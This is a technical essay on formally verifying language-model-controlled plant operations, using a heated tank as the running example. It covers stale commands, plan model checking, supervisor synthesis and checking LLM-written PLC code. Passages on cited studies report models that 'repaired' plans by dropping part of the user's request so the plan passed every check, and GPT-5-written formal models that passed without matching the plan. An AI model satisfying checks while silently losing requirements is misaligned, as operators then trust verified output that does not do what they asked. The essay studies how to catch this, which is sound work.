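To prove the code correct, engineers state that it matches the formula for every level and duration, then try to derive this from its instructions. Here the derivation fails for a 14-minute drain, which exposes the bug. A function this small also allows a cruder proof, since a computer can try all 1,001 levels with all 65,536 durations, about 66 million pairs, in moments. For larger programs, engineers write the derivation in a proof assistant, a tool in which a small trusted program checks every step.

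This used to take an enormous amount of work. The standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists it as the first general-purpose kernel with a formal proof, completed in 2009. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. Few plant engineers would have considered writing about 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

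Language models have reduced the work needed for formal verification. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that they can write proofs despite making mistakes, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs started from 239 existing test programs and show that the code exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 MB.

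A proof of that kind would miss the bug in the drain gate, because the wrapped subtraction gives a wrong answer without causing a crash. A gate needs a proof that its output matches a specification. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude has produced a proof of this stronger kind, showing that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard. The checking code of a gate like the tank's is tiny by comparison, so the labour of proving it is no longer a good reason to leave it unproved.

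Every proof still depends on a trusted base, the components it assumes are correct. A proof about source code assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly, unless engineers use a compiler with its own proof, such as CompCert. Claude's library proofs don't depend on the compiler because they concern the compiled instructions, but they still rely on a model of the processor and of Linux. If a gate runs as a script on an ordinary server, the trusted base includes the interpreter, the operating system and any database the script consults, which together are much larger than the gate.

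### Commands that go stale

A gate with perfect code can still let a harmful command through if the plant changes after the check. Suppose the drain gate approves a 6-minute drain at a level of 65%, and the command then waits two minutes for a person to confirm it. Meanwhile, a technician at the local panel drains some water by hand. The level can be down to 55% when the approved drain starts and 25% when it ends, with the heater on. The approved drain is then a stale command, which means it was admissible when checked but is no longer admissible when it takes effect.

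Approvals can stay in force for far longer than two minutes. Wang and colleagues' gate stores each script it has approved so that an identical script can skip the simulation. These approvals do not expire, so if operators later tighten the bounds, an old script can still run until someone cancels its approval by hand.

D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested where the last check has to take place. In their example, a language model at an assembly station decides to restart a conveyor just before an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. Each command in their system carries the time of the decision, a limit on its age, and the conditions it relies on, such as "the line is running". A gate checks these conditions against a database that holds a copy of the plant's state, and checks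 them again just before it releases the command. Operators can add their own conditions, and they need to because the gate released the command after every pause when the condition about the line was left out.

The experiments used six set-ups: a single server, a server divided into networked containers, a server with processor cores reserved for each component, a wide-area link, a local wireless network, and a pair of small embedded boards. Another experiment used OpenPLC, a software PLC. D'Agati and colleagues decided in advance when to pause the line in each trial, so they knew independently of the gate which commands had become obsolete.

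Checking a command against a database copy of the line's state always leaves an interval in which a change can go undetected. The controller holds the actual state, and each change reaches the database after some delay δ. A check at time t therefore reads the state as it was at t − δ, while the command takes effect at a later time t′. If the operator pauses the line between t − δ and t′, the check cannot detect it. Faster equipment shortens the interval but can't remove it, because the command always takes effect after the check. Recording the approval in the database in one indivisible step doesn't remove it either, because although this establishes whether a change came before or after the approval, the command still has to travel to the controller.

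The period in which the check missed at least half of the pauses varied with the network. It ran from 6 to 16 milliseconds after the command was submitted in the container set-up, from 20 to 40 milliseconds on the wireless network, and from 160 to 200 milliseconds on the wide-area link. The longest delay tested was 200 milliseconds.

For some quantities, a margin is enough to allow for the age of a reading. The tank's level falls by less than 0.01 percentage points in 100 milliseconds, so a slightly higher threshold covers a reading that old. No margin works for a pause button, because pressing it immediately and completely changes the state of the line.

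### Checking inside the scan

The interval between the check and the output disappears if the controller makes the last check in the same scan that carries out the command. A PLC reads its inputs only once per scan, so if the controller is the only program that can change the state of the line, nothing can change that state between the check and the output. A pause that arrives during the scan takes effect in the next one and stops the conveyor as usual.

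The simplest check of this kind is an interlock that tests whether the line is running. If the operator pauses and resumes the line after the model has made its decision but before the command arrives, the interlock lets the command through because the line is running again. Someone may have moved a part or reached into the machine in the meantime.

A *version-conditional command* closes this gap. The controller keeps a version number for the state of the line and increases it at every change. If the number was 41 at the last check on the database, the command carries the number 41, and the controller executes it only if the number is still 41 in the scan that would carry it out. Pausing the line raises the number to 42 and resuming raises it to 43, so the controller rejects the command even though the line is running again. The model can then read the plant's state again and propose a new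 command.

D'Agati and colleagues compared the options in the container set-up. The gate first checked each command against the database, and the totals include the trials in which it blocked the command at that point:

| Last check in the controller | Acted on a paused line, after a pause | Executed on a running line, after a pause and resumption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
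| Interlock in the scan | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Version comparison in the scan | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

D'Agati and colleagues point out that the zeros are unsurprising and confirm the design. The large counts depend on when the researchers chose to pause the line, so they are weak evidence of how often a real plant would have the problem. On OpenPLC, about one in six commands acted on a paused line when there was no check in the scan, and none did with either check. All the controllers were software, and on OpenPLC the "effect" was a change to a stored number. A real heater that takes 30 seconds to respond still needs a margin for that delay.

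The guarantee can be proved in a few lines, but only under assumptions that an engineer has to check for each plant. Only the controller may change the state. The state's version number must advance with every relevant change, and the database must store each state together with its number. No number may be reused while an old command could still carry it. The OpenPLC program would fail this last condition in long use, because its counter returns to zero when the controller restarts and wraps around after about 327 seconds. The guarantee also covers only data that the controller owns. If a command depends on both the state of the line and a recipe held in another system, the check uses a copy of the recipe, and nothing protects against the original changing before the command takes effect.

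### What the extra check costs

A version number can also make the gate refuse valid commands. If unrelated changes advance the number at random λ times a second, and Δ seconds pass between the two readings, the chance of refusing a valid command is 1 − e^(−λΔ). With 20 changes a second and a gap of 5 milliseconds, the chance is about 10%. In the container set-up, a single version number for the whole plant made the gate refuse 12% of valid commands at 20 unrelated changes a second and 64% at 100.

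Version numbers that cover only the quantities a command relies on avoided these refusals, except when one of the quantities was a constantly changing measurement. D'Agati and colleagues replayed a recording from a hydraulic rig and submitted commands that required the pressure to stay below a threshold. The pressure never crossed it, but the gate refused 37% of the commands because the reading kept changing. Advancing the version number only when the pressure crossed the threshold eliminated these false refusals. For the tank, the version number would similarly track whether the level is at least 60%, rather than the level itself. However, the database must then re-evaluate the conditions whenever a reading changes. With 10,000 registered conditions, it processed only about 5 to 11 updates a second, depending on how it stored them.

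The gate is otherwise fast enough for supervisory control. On one core of a small embedded board, it validated 148 to 168 commands a second, and the tank needs only one a minute.

Stop commands need different treatment, because a gate that withholds one when its information is out of date could do great harm. D'Agati and colleagues let every correctly formed supervisory stop through and leave emergency stops to separate safety equipment. A stop also cancels any earlier command to the same machine that is still waiting for its last check. The gate released a restart after the stop in 238 of 330 trials before they added this rule, and in none of the trials with it.

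Checking a command just before execution matters more the longer the command has waited. D'Agati and colleagues used a workshop's production log to measure how often an idle machine's situation changed between a decision and its execution. Within a minute, it changed in fewer than 1% of cases when decisions were spread evenly over the idle time, and in 14% when they were made at the moment a machine fell idle. After an hour, it changed in 5 to 43% of cases. These rates come from a single workshop. A language model typically adds a delay of seconds, but a person who must approve its proposal may take much longer. Human confirmation, which plants add for safety, can therefore be a main source of stale commands, so each command has to be checked again after the person approves it.

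## Procedures and sequences of actions

A gate can correctly allow every command in a start-up that still fails because the commands came in the wrong order. Suppose the heated tank takes in acidic water through an inlet valve, and the water needs a neutralising powder before heating. The start-up consists of adding the powder, filling the tank and switching on the heater. The powder hatch lies below the waterline, so an interlock keeps it shut while the tank holds water. A second interlock keeps the drain shut while the heater is on, and also while the water is acidic, because the sewer cannot take acid. A third keeps the heater off unless the tank is full.

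Now suppose the language-model operator fills the tank first, which no interlock prevents. The hatch then stays shut because the tank is full, and the drain stays shut because the water is acidic. The heater still switches on and off, so the plant doesn't look stuck, but no sequence of commands can now produce hot, neutral water.

### States and temporal formulas

A *finite-state machine* makes such dead ends visible. It consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, a finite set of events, and a list of transitions, each giving the state that an event leads to from another state. For the start-up, a state records whether the tank is full, whether it contains powder and whether the heater is on. That gives eight combinations, and the interlocks leave six of them reachable:

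| State | Tank | Powder | Heater | Permitted commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | empty | no | off | add powder → B, fill → E |
| B | empty | yes | off | fill → C |
| C | full | yes | off | heater on → D, drain → A |
| D (goal) | full | yes | on | heater off → C |
| E | full | no | off | heater on → F |
| F | full | no | on | heater off → E |

E and F are the dead end. The machine treats each command as complete before the next one starts, so it leaves out the minutes the tank takes to fill.

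Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli applied to computer programs in 1977, expresses requirements on whole runs of such a machine. It adds a few operators to "not" (¬) and "and" (∧). G p means that p holds in every state of the run, and F p that p holds in at least one. p U q means that q holds at some point and p holds in every state before it. The tank needs an ordering, a prohibition and an eventual arrival:

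- ¬on U powder: the heater stays off until the powder is in.
- G ¬(on ∧ empty): the heater is never on with the tank empty.
- F (on ∧ full ∧ powder): the tank eventually reaches its goal.

The prohibition is a safety property, and the arrival is a liveness property. The ordering combines both, because the until operator U also requires the powder to go in eventually.

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that must approach a ball, pick it up, approach a small conifer and release the ball there. Its formula is F(A ∧ F(B ∧ F(C ∧ F D))), where the letters stand for the four events. This requires the events to happen in that order at some point, but it doesn't forbid the robot from also dropping the ball somewhere else on the way, which would require the operator U or G.

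### How a model checker tests a plan

Suppose the language model proposes "fill, heater on, add powder". A model checker tests the plan as follows:

1. It combines the plan with the plant's machine, so that each combined state records the plant's state and how many steps of the plan are complete.
2. It turns each requirement into a small machine that recognises violations.
3. It follows every possible transition from the start and records each combined state, so that it never explores one twice.
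4. If it finds a violation of a safety property, it outputs the path that led there. This path is the counterexample.
5. For a liveness property, it looks for a path that ends or goes round in a loop without ever reaching the goal.
6. If it runs out of new states without finding a violation, the plan satisfies the requirement in every run of the model.

Here the checker returns A → E → F, because the heater comes on at the second step with no powder in the tank. The language model can use this path to revise its plan, but the path is a little misleading. The violation occurs at the second step, while the fatal mistake was filling the tank at the first. A model that merely swaps the last two steps will find the hatch locked. A more useful report would add that the goal became unreachable after "fill". The corrected plan, "add powder, fill, heater on", follows A → B → C → D. The heater is off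 until D, the powder is in from B onwards, and D is the goal, so all three formulas hold. ∎

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, measured how the level of detail in error reports affects success rates. GPT-5 planned 28 missions for simulated trucks, robot arms, drones and other machines, five times each. The runs succeeded 87.9% of the time when the model received a diagnosis of each failure, 63.6% when it was told only that an error had occurred, and 54.3% without replanning.

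Repairs can also lose part of the request. In one mission, two trucks had to drive at the same time. After receiving a report that the trucks would collide, the models sometimes sent one after the other. This was safe and passed every check, but it was not what the user had asked for. Dai and colleagues counted these runs as failures, but the checker could not, because none of its formulas required the trucks to drive at the same time.

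A plan can also satisfy a requirement only because the requirement's condition is never met. For example, any plan that never switches the heater on satisfies "whenever the heater is on, the powder is in". The tool in *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) therefore checks whether the condition is ever met, and flags the result if it isn't.

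### Liveness in a finished plan

A checker can prove that a finished plan eventually closes every drain it opens, because the plan already contains the later commands. No gate can enforce this property by blocking commands. There are finitely many combined states, so a run that never closes an opened drain must either stop at the end of the plan or return to a combined state it has already visited. The checker can find both kinds of run in a finite search.

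*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) applied this to agents that respond to computer security alerts. The agent writes its plan as a restricted Python program, and fixed code converts the program into a finite-state machine for the model checker nuXmv. One rule requires the agent to eventually resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven faulty versions of a plan, each breaking one rule. The checker caught all seven before any step ran, while a simplified system that judged each call separately caught one. They chose the rules to go beyond what call-by-call checks can express, so the result shows that checking a whole plan can catch kinds of errors that those checks miss. It does not measure how often real plans go wrong.

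The proof depends on the plan running to its end. *UPPAAi* (2026), which connects Claude to the model checker UPPAAL, includes a box-sorting system. The requirement that every box is eventually sorted failed only because the UPPAAL model allowed one component to stand idle forever. Engineers usually add an assumption that each component eventually acts, and someone then has to make sure that the real equipment does. If the language model changes the plan partway through, the proof no longer applies and the checker has to run again.

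### Computing the permitted commands in advance

Supervisor synthesis, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s, does not wait for a plan. It computes, for every state, all the commands that avoid forbidden states and keep the goal reachable. Engineers divide the events into controllable ones, which the supervisor can refuse, and uncontrollable ones, such as leaks and breakdowns. They also mark the forbidden states and the goal. The algorithm then works by deletion:

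1. Delete the forbidden states.
2. Delete every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state, and repeat until nothing changes.
3. Delete every state that has no path to the goal through the remaining states.
4. If step 3 deleted anything, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The supervisor allows a command if and only if it leads to a remaining state. Step 3 matters because a supervisor that blocks every command is safe but prevents the task from being completed.

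Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, adapt the method to language-model agents and prove that no other safe supervisor that keeps the goal reachable allows more. Take any such supervisor, and let Y be the set of states the system can reach under it. No state in Y is forbidden, no uncontrollable event leads out of Y, and every state in Y has a path to the goal inside Y. The algorithm therefore never has a reason to delete a first state from Y, so it deletes none of them. Every command the other supervisor allows leads to a state in Y, and the computed supervisor allows it too. ∎

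For the tank, the forbidden state is F, where the heater is on in acidic water. Deleting F leaves E with no path to the goal, so E is deleted too. A, B, C and D remain. The only command that the interlocks allow but the supervisor blocks is "fill" in state A. The tank therefore needs only one more interlock, to keep the inlet shut until the powder is in.

If a leak in the inlet valve can fill the tank, an uncontrollable event leads from A to E, and the algorithm deletes A, the starting state. This proves that no control program can guarantee a successful start-up with this equipment, so the engineers have to change the plant, for example by fitting a second inlet valve. Gu and Zhu reach a similar result for an agent that releases new software. When an incident can freeze all releases after a rollout has begun, the agent can deploy safely only if the supervisor can block a later step of the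 rollout.

Once the table exists, each decision is a lookup. But a language model often tries again after a refusal, which takes time and money. Gu and Zhu prove that these retries can take arbitrarily more time and money under the most permissive supervisor than under a stricter one, because an early step that the permissive supervisor allows may lead to a state where the model keeps proposing forbidden commands.

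### Trials with language models

In the 2025 paper that also tested a language model on two laboratory heaters, Vyas and Mercangöz studied recovery from faults as a search through a finite-state machine. They generated 20 random machines at each of ten sizes, from 4 states and 4 transitions to 25 states and 300 transitions. The language model received the full list of transitions and had to propose a path from a state representing a fault to one representing normal operation. A checker tested whether each transition in the path existed. If one didn't, the model got up to five more attempts, each with a report of the failure.

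*A Two-Stage Reflection and Reprompting Framework* (Hu and Mercangöz, 2026) used a model of a manufacturing cell where three incoming lines compete for one workstation. The cell can come to a standstill even if each step is possible when taken, as in the tank. Each language model had to find a sequence of steps that produced an exact final arrangement of parts. After a failure, it had to diagnose the error in a fixed format before proposing a new sequence, with at most ten attempts in all. Each model tried each of the six tasks five times.

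| Task | Model | Valid at first attempt | Valid after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random machines | GPT-4o | 93% | 100% |
| Random machines | GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 100% |
| Random machines | Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 53% | 61% |
| Manufacturing cell | GPT-4o | 57% | 100% |
| Manufacturing cell | DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 100% |
| Manufacturing cell | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 97% |

Feedback helped the stronger models but did little for the weakest. On machines with 20 or 25 states, Llama found a valid path in only 30% of cases. Vyas and Mercangöz report that after most re-prompts, the model repeated a path it had already tried, despite instructions to avoid those. In their later tutorial, Vyas and colleagues recommend basing the retry limit on how often the same kind of failure recurs rather than using a fixed number.

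The random machines were easy in one respect, because the shortest path averaged under four steps at every size. An ordinary search program would solve all of them exactly and almost instantly. The study therefore shows that a language model can use a checker's feedback, but it gives no reason to prefer one over a search program for finding the path. The checker tested only whether transitions existed and did not cover ordering rules or physics.

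Rules about order make the task harder, even for much newer models. *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 planning problems with constraints such as "tighten nut 1 before nut 2". GPT-5.6 Sol produced a valid plan for 26.5% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 for 31%. Both models answered without writing out intermediate reasoning, which probably lowered their scores. Most failures were steps that were impossible at that point in the plan. Small models that Xu and colleagues trained with a verifier's feedback produced valid plans for 70.5% to 76% of the problems.

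One of the small models was then connected to a robot arm that stacks blocks. In 30 trials the verifier accepted 19 plans, and the arm completed 14 of them. The other five failed because the arm placed a block badly or could not reach the top of the stack. The plans were correct, but the verifier's model did not include grip or reach.

In *As You Wish*, Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026) checked plans for farm robots with the model checker SPIN. One language model wrote the plan, another wrote the formula for checking it, and a third judged whether sample runs of the formula matched the request. The system succeeded in 63 of 70 trials. The successes included a request to plant 300 feet of beans in a field measuring about 285 by 275 feet. A robot following the verified plan would leave the field, because no formula required it to stay inside.

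Having a language model write the formal model of the plant as well as the plan adds another source of error. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had GPT-5 translate plans and their goals into input for a model checker. Among the plans that got a verdict, 95.9% of the verdicts were right, compared with 99.6% when GPT-5 judged the plans itself. Some translations passed the check without matching the original plan. In a plant, the formal model should come from the engineers or from fixed code that reads the control logic.

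### Where the states become too many

Ten valves with two positions each and three pumps with three states each have 2¹⁰ × 3³ = 27,648 combinations. A checker that examines a million combinations a second covers them in about 0.03 seconds. Forty valves alone have 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 10¹², which would take nearly 13 days, and sixty would take more than 36,000 years.

These counts limit synthesis and plan search much more than plan checking. If only the plan changes the plant's state, replaying 20 steps visits 21 states, however many valves there are. This is the best argument for letting a language model propose sequences, because a wrong proposal wastes little time when it can be checked quickly. In tests by Xu and colleagues, two conventional planners often hit a 300-second limit on problems with up to 50 blocks, while GPT-5.6 Sol's response time stayed fairly steady.

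Symbolic methods recover some of the lost ground by describing sets of states with formulas instead of listing them. "Valve 7 is closed" covers half of the 2⁴⁰ states, about 550 billion, in a single condition. Bounded model checking goes further and writes all runs of k steps that violate a property P as one formula:

Init(s₀) ∧ Trans(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(s₀, …, sₖ)

Init describes the permitted starting states, and Trans describes the permitted steps. A solver looks for values that make the formula true. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, no run of k steps violates P. A controller that runs for years could still violate P after step k. A plan has a last step, so a large enough k covers it completely, provided k also counts anything the plant may do by itself.

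Some rules can be proved without searching through the system's states. Gu and Zhu treat each human approval as a token that one action uses up. The number of unused tokens equals approvals minus actions and can never fall below zero, so there are never more actions than approvals, whatever the size of the system. Engineers can also reduce the search by checking separate sections of a plant one at a time. Two sections of 20 valves each have about 2 million states in total when checked separately, compared with about 10¹² when checked together. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a method that proves the same requirements for combinations of verified robot programs, under stated assumptions. For a plant, the assumptions would have to cover whatever the sections share, such as a steam supply.

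None of these methods removes the worst case. Synthesis becomes harder still when the supervisor cannot observe every event. *On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems* (2025) notes that this problem is PSPACE-hard, so in practice computing time may grow exponentially with the size of the plant. A checker may therefore run out of time and give an inconclusive result, which the system should treat as a rejection. In one *UPPAAi* session, a verification that had timed out kept running in the background and blocked every later request, even after a stop command from the tool's own window.

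### Failures and interventions midway

Allowing for equipment failures makes the number of runs to check large again. Suppose any one of 40 valves may stick in its current position before any of a plan's 20 steps. The checker then has 40 × 20 = 800 extra runs to examine. If two valves may stick, there are 780 pairs of valves and 400 combinations of times, which makes 312,000 runs. A checker can still examine that many, but if every valve may fail at any time, there are too many runs to list. Engineers therefore have to decide how many simultaneous failures the proof will cover.

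*RECEIPT* (2026) uses two model checkers to verify a protocol for agents that send commands to running programs. The checkers explored every possible order of events, allowing for the program to exit between any two steps. The system violated five of seven properties without the protocol's rules and none with them. Each time a rule was removed, both checkers returned the shortest sequence of events that led to a violation.

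A person can also put the plant into a state that the plan never reaches, for example if a technician fills the tank by hand just after the powder goes in. The plan's next step, "fill", then no longer makes sense, and the proof does not cover what follows. A synthesised supervisor handles this better because its table has an entry for every remaining state. The tank is now in state C, where the table allows "heater on". If the technician instead fills the tank before the powder goes in, the tank is in state E, which has no entry in the table.

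Gu and Zhu model human decisions as uncontrollable events, so the supervisor accounts for them in advance. If an event occurs that the model does not allow for, their system stops accepting commands and calls a person. In a plant, the equipment also needs a safe state to wait in, and the engineers have to identify one for each step before the procedure starts.

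## Controller code written by a language model

Language models can also write the PLC programs that serve as the interlocks a plan relies on. Formal verification has got further here than in any other use of language models in plants. The model finishes its work before the plant starts, and the plant then runs an ordinary program that always does the same thing given the same inputs and memory. A proof about that program holds whoever wrote it. Researchers were already model checking PLC programs in 2000, long before these language models existed.

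### How a PLC runs a program

The international standard for PLC programming, IEC 61131-3, defines several languages. A ladder diagram looks like relay wiring. Each line, or rung, has contacts that test variables and usually ends in a coil that sets a variable. Function block diagrams connect boxes with wires, and sequential function charts show steps and the conditions for moving between them. Structured Text resembles Pascal, which makes it the usual choice for language models, but ladder diagrams are more common in factories. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) puts their share at over 60% of installed PLC programs in North American and Japanese manufacturing.

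The program runs in scans, whatever language it is written in. The controller copies all its inputs into memory at the start of each scan, so an input cannot change halfway through. The lines then run from top to bottom, and the outputs change only at the end. A variable keeps its value from one scan to the next unless the program overwrites it. If two lines write to the same variable, the later value replaces the earlier one, which never reaches the equipment.

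In mathematical terms, the program is a function f. If sₙ is the controller's memory after scan n and iₙ₊₁ is the next set of inputs, then

sₙ₊₁ = f(sₙ, iₙ₊₁).

A verifier places f in an endless loop and lets every input take any value in every scan. A proof then covers all sequences of readings, including physically impossible ones in which the tank empties in 20 milliseconds. The verifier checks the properties at the end of each scan, when the outputs are final.

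### Two lines of code, proved and then broken

Suppose a language model writes this interlock for the heated tank, with the level in tenths of a per cent:

```
level_ok := level >= 375;
heater   := request AND level_ok;
```

The first line records whether the level is at least 37.5%. The second line turns the heater on only if the supervisory program requests it and the level is high enough. The required property P is that, at the end of every scan, the heater is off or the level read in that scan is at least 37.5%.

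In bounded model checking of a PLC program, each of the k steps is one scan with fresh inputs. Both variables start as false. For k = 2, the solver that searches for a violation of P has to satisfy all of these conditions at once:

- level_ok₁ = (level₁ ≥ 375) and heater₁ = request₁ ∧ level_ok₁
- level_ok₂ = (level₂ ≥ 375) and heater₂ = request₂ ∧ level_ok₂
- (heater₁ ∧ level₁ < 375) or (heater₂ ∧ level₂ < 375)

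No values violate P in the first two scans, which proves that P holds for those scans. The solver reasons about the inequalities directly, so it does not have to try all 65,536 values of a 16-bit level. But even a proof for 1,000 scans of 20 milliseconds each would cover only 20 seconds of operation.

*k-induction* removes the time limit by adding a second part to the proof. The base case shows that P holds in the first k scans. The inductive step shows that if P holds in any k consecutive scans, it also holds in the next one. For the interlock, k = 1 is enough.

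**Base case.** The first scan reads some level₁ and request₁. If the heater is on at the end of the scan, the second line requires level_ok₁ to be true, and the first line makes it true only if level₁ is at least 375. P therefore holds after scan 1.

**Inductive step.** Take any values of level_ok and heater after scan n for which P holds, even values that no real run could produce. Scan n + 1 reads new inputs, and the first line overwrites level_ok using the new level. If the heater is on at the end of this scan, level_okₙ₊₁ is true, so levelₙ₊₁ is at least 375. P therefore holds after scan n + 1. ∎

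Together, the two parts cover every scan the controller runs. This step doesn't use its assumption about scan n, because each scan overwrites both variables.

Now suppose the model writes the same two lines in the opposite order:

```
heater   := request AND level_ok;
level_ok := level >= 375;
```

The program still compiles, and it looks just as reasonable. With k = 1, bounded model checking finds nothing, because level_ok starts as false and the heater cannot come on in the first scan. With k = 2, it can return this counterexample:

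| Scan | Level read | Request | Heater at end of scan | level_ok at end of scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | on | off | true |
| 2 | 37.4% | on | on | false |

In scan 2, the first line uses the value of level_ok from scan 1, so the heater comes on although the level is now too low. A test that holds the level steady at 50% and then at 20% would probably miss this, since the heater turns off one scan later. The delay hardly matters for the tank, whose level falls by less than 0.002 percentage points in 20 milliseconds. It could matter in a motor controller that must never switch on forward and reverse together.

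### PLCverif at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has used this kind of checking on its own plants for years. *PLCverif*, by Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, describes the tool that CERN's engineers released internally in 2019 and as open source in 2020. An engineer supplies a Siemens PLC program and a requirement, which can be either an assertion in the code or a standard sentence with blanks, such as "if … is true at the end of the cycle, then … is true too". For the tank, the blanks would hold "the heater is on" and "the level is at least 375".

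PLCverif translates the program into a mathematical model and removes the parts that cannot affect the requirement. It then passes the model and the requirement to one of several existing model checkers. If the requirement fails, the engineer gets a counterexample, which PLCverif can export as a file of input values to replay on a simulator or a real PLC.

The engineers used the tool on the personnel protection system of the Super Proton Synchrotron, one of CERN's accelerators. *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software* (2022) reports that the tool exposed errors in the program and weaknesses in the specification before the system went into service. In *Application of formal methods to critical control systems at CERN*, Fernández Adiego (2025) calls model checking a key approach for CERN's critical PLC programs.

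Large programs are still hard to verify. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report that numeric inputs are a main cause of state-space explosion, and that some CERN programs are too large to verify as a whole. One technique they were considering starts by replacing every function in the program with one that may return anything. If the requirement holds with these replacements, it holds for the real program. If it fails, the engineer checks whether the real functions could return the values that caused the failure. If they could not, the engineer restores one of those functions and tries again. In the worst case, the engineer has to restore every function, and the program is as hard to verify as before.

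Some code can't be checked directly because the vendor keeps it hidden. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025), a case study by CERN and the German accelerator centre GSI, involved such functions. The engineers wrote a substitute for one of them from its timing diagram and used PLCverif to check that the substitute matched the diagram. The proof of the whole program therefore also depends on the diagram describing the hidden function correctly.

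### ESBMC-PLC and ladder diagrams

Unlike PLCverif, the tool described in *ESBMC-PLC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) reads ladder diagrams. It converts a diagram into a scan loop and gives the loop to ESBMC, an existing model checker that supports bounded model checking and k-induction. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior introduced the tool in June 2026 and revised it in October.

Dantas and colleagues tested the verifier on 241 variants of benchmark programs. It proved 127 safe and found violations in 90. It could not check 17 because they used features it does not support. It also reported the remaining seven as safe, but a second check found that those verdicts depended on an arithmetic overflow, so Dantas and colleagues do not count them as correct.

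No verdict contradicted the benchmark's labels after one label was corrected. The benchmark had labelled a motor interlock unsafe, but ESBMC-PLC proved it safe. The label came from an earlier tool that let the second rung read the first coil's value from the previous scan. On a real PLC, the second rung reads the value the first has just written. The two versions of the tank's interlock differ in the same way.

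Dantas and colleagues wrote 217 of the 241 variants themselves, so agreement with the labels is weaker evidence than it seems. A comparison with PLCverif is more convincing. After they converted the programs to a language PLCverif accepts, it gave the same result as ESBMC-PLC on all 207 that it could run.

#### Why the route through C fails

Engineers could do without a special tool for ladder diagrams by using the open-source compiler MATIEC to turn PLC programs into C, which ESBMC can read. This method found nearly all the same violations, but it proved only 2 of the 127 safe programs to be safe.

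The cause is a flag that MATIEC attaches to each variable. When the flag is set, the program skips any write to that variable. Nothing in these programs sets the flag, but the inductive step may start from any state, including one in which the flag is set and the heater is stuck on. The property fails from that state. When Dantas and colleagues added the fact that no variable has this flag set, and a similar fact for counters, ESBMC proved 117 more programs through C. An inductive step may therefore fail only because the verifier lacks a fact about which states can occur, even if the program is correct.

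#### A light switch that never works

One of the examples, which comes with a commercial PLC board, is a controller for a stairwell light. It has two rungs. The first should toggle the light when someone presses a button, and the second turns the light on for 20 seconds when a sensor detects motion.

A verifier can refute a property because the property is wrong, even though the program is correct. For example, an engineer might expect the light to be on only when the sensor currently detects motion or someone has switched the light on with a button. ESBMC-PLC refutes this property in two scans, because the timer keeps the light on after the motion stops.

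The tool also warned that two coils on the first rung could act on the same variable in one scan, which is a real bug. When someone presses the button, the first coil sets the variable to true. The second coil, which is meant to switch the light off if it is already on, reads this new value and resets the variable to false before the scan ends. The button can therefore never turn on the light, and nothing in the drawing indicates this.

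#### Checking the translation

If a verifier translates the diagram incorrectly, its proof applies to a different program. Dantas and colleagues guard against this in several ways, including proving by hand that one pass through the generated loop has the same effect as one scan of the diagram, under eight stated assumptions. The proof covers the translation as they define it, but not the code that implements it.

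The tool can check that code by comparing its loop with MATIEC's C version of the same program. A solver searches for inputs and starting memory that would make the two versions differ after one scan. The tool then repeats the search with one output deliberately inverted, to confirm that the comparison can detect a difference. Of the 229 benchmark variants tested, 210 matched. Thirteen differed, all because the tool ignored an input that switches a user-written block on and off. The check covers only one scan, so it would miss a mistake in how a timer behaves over several scans.

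ESBMC-PLC also rejects programs that it cannot translate exactly. This makes its proofs more reliable but limits its use. Among 413 ladder programs from public software projects, it accepted 115, or 28%. The comparison with MATIEC ran successfully on 104 of them and found no differences. The most common cause of rejection was a block that does arithmetic or copies a value, and real plants use such blocks routinely. The accepted programs were also mostly tiny, with a median of six contacts, coils and blocks.

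### Properties that depend on a longer history

Suppose the tank has two redundant interlock channels. To ignore brief splashes, each channel passes the low-level signal through two variables, so that the signal reaches the output one scan late:

```
a2 := a1;   a1 := low;
b2 := b1;   b1 := low;
```

The outputs a2 and b2 should always agree, and they do in every real run because both channels start out the same and read the same signal. But induction with k = 1 fails because it may start from a state in which a2 and b2 agree while a1 is true and b1 is false, and the outputs then differ after the next scan. The proof works with k = 2 because the program has copied the same signal into a1 and b1 by the end of the second scan, so the outputs agree after the third.

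ESBMC cannot use this argument. After a wrong verdict, its developers changed the inductive step so that it checks the property in every scan of the window before assuming it. Because the first scan starts from an arbitrary state, the step succeeds only if a single scan from any state leaves the property true. The tank's two-line interlock meets this condition, as do all 127 programs that ESBMC-PLC proved safe. When Dantas and colleagues undid the change, ESBMC could prove properties of longer signal chains, but it also gave the wrong verdict again.

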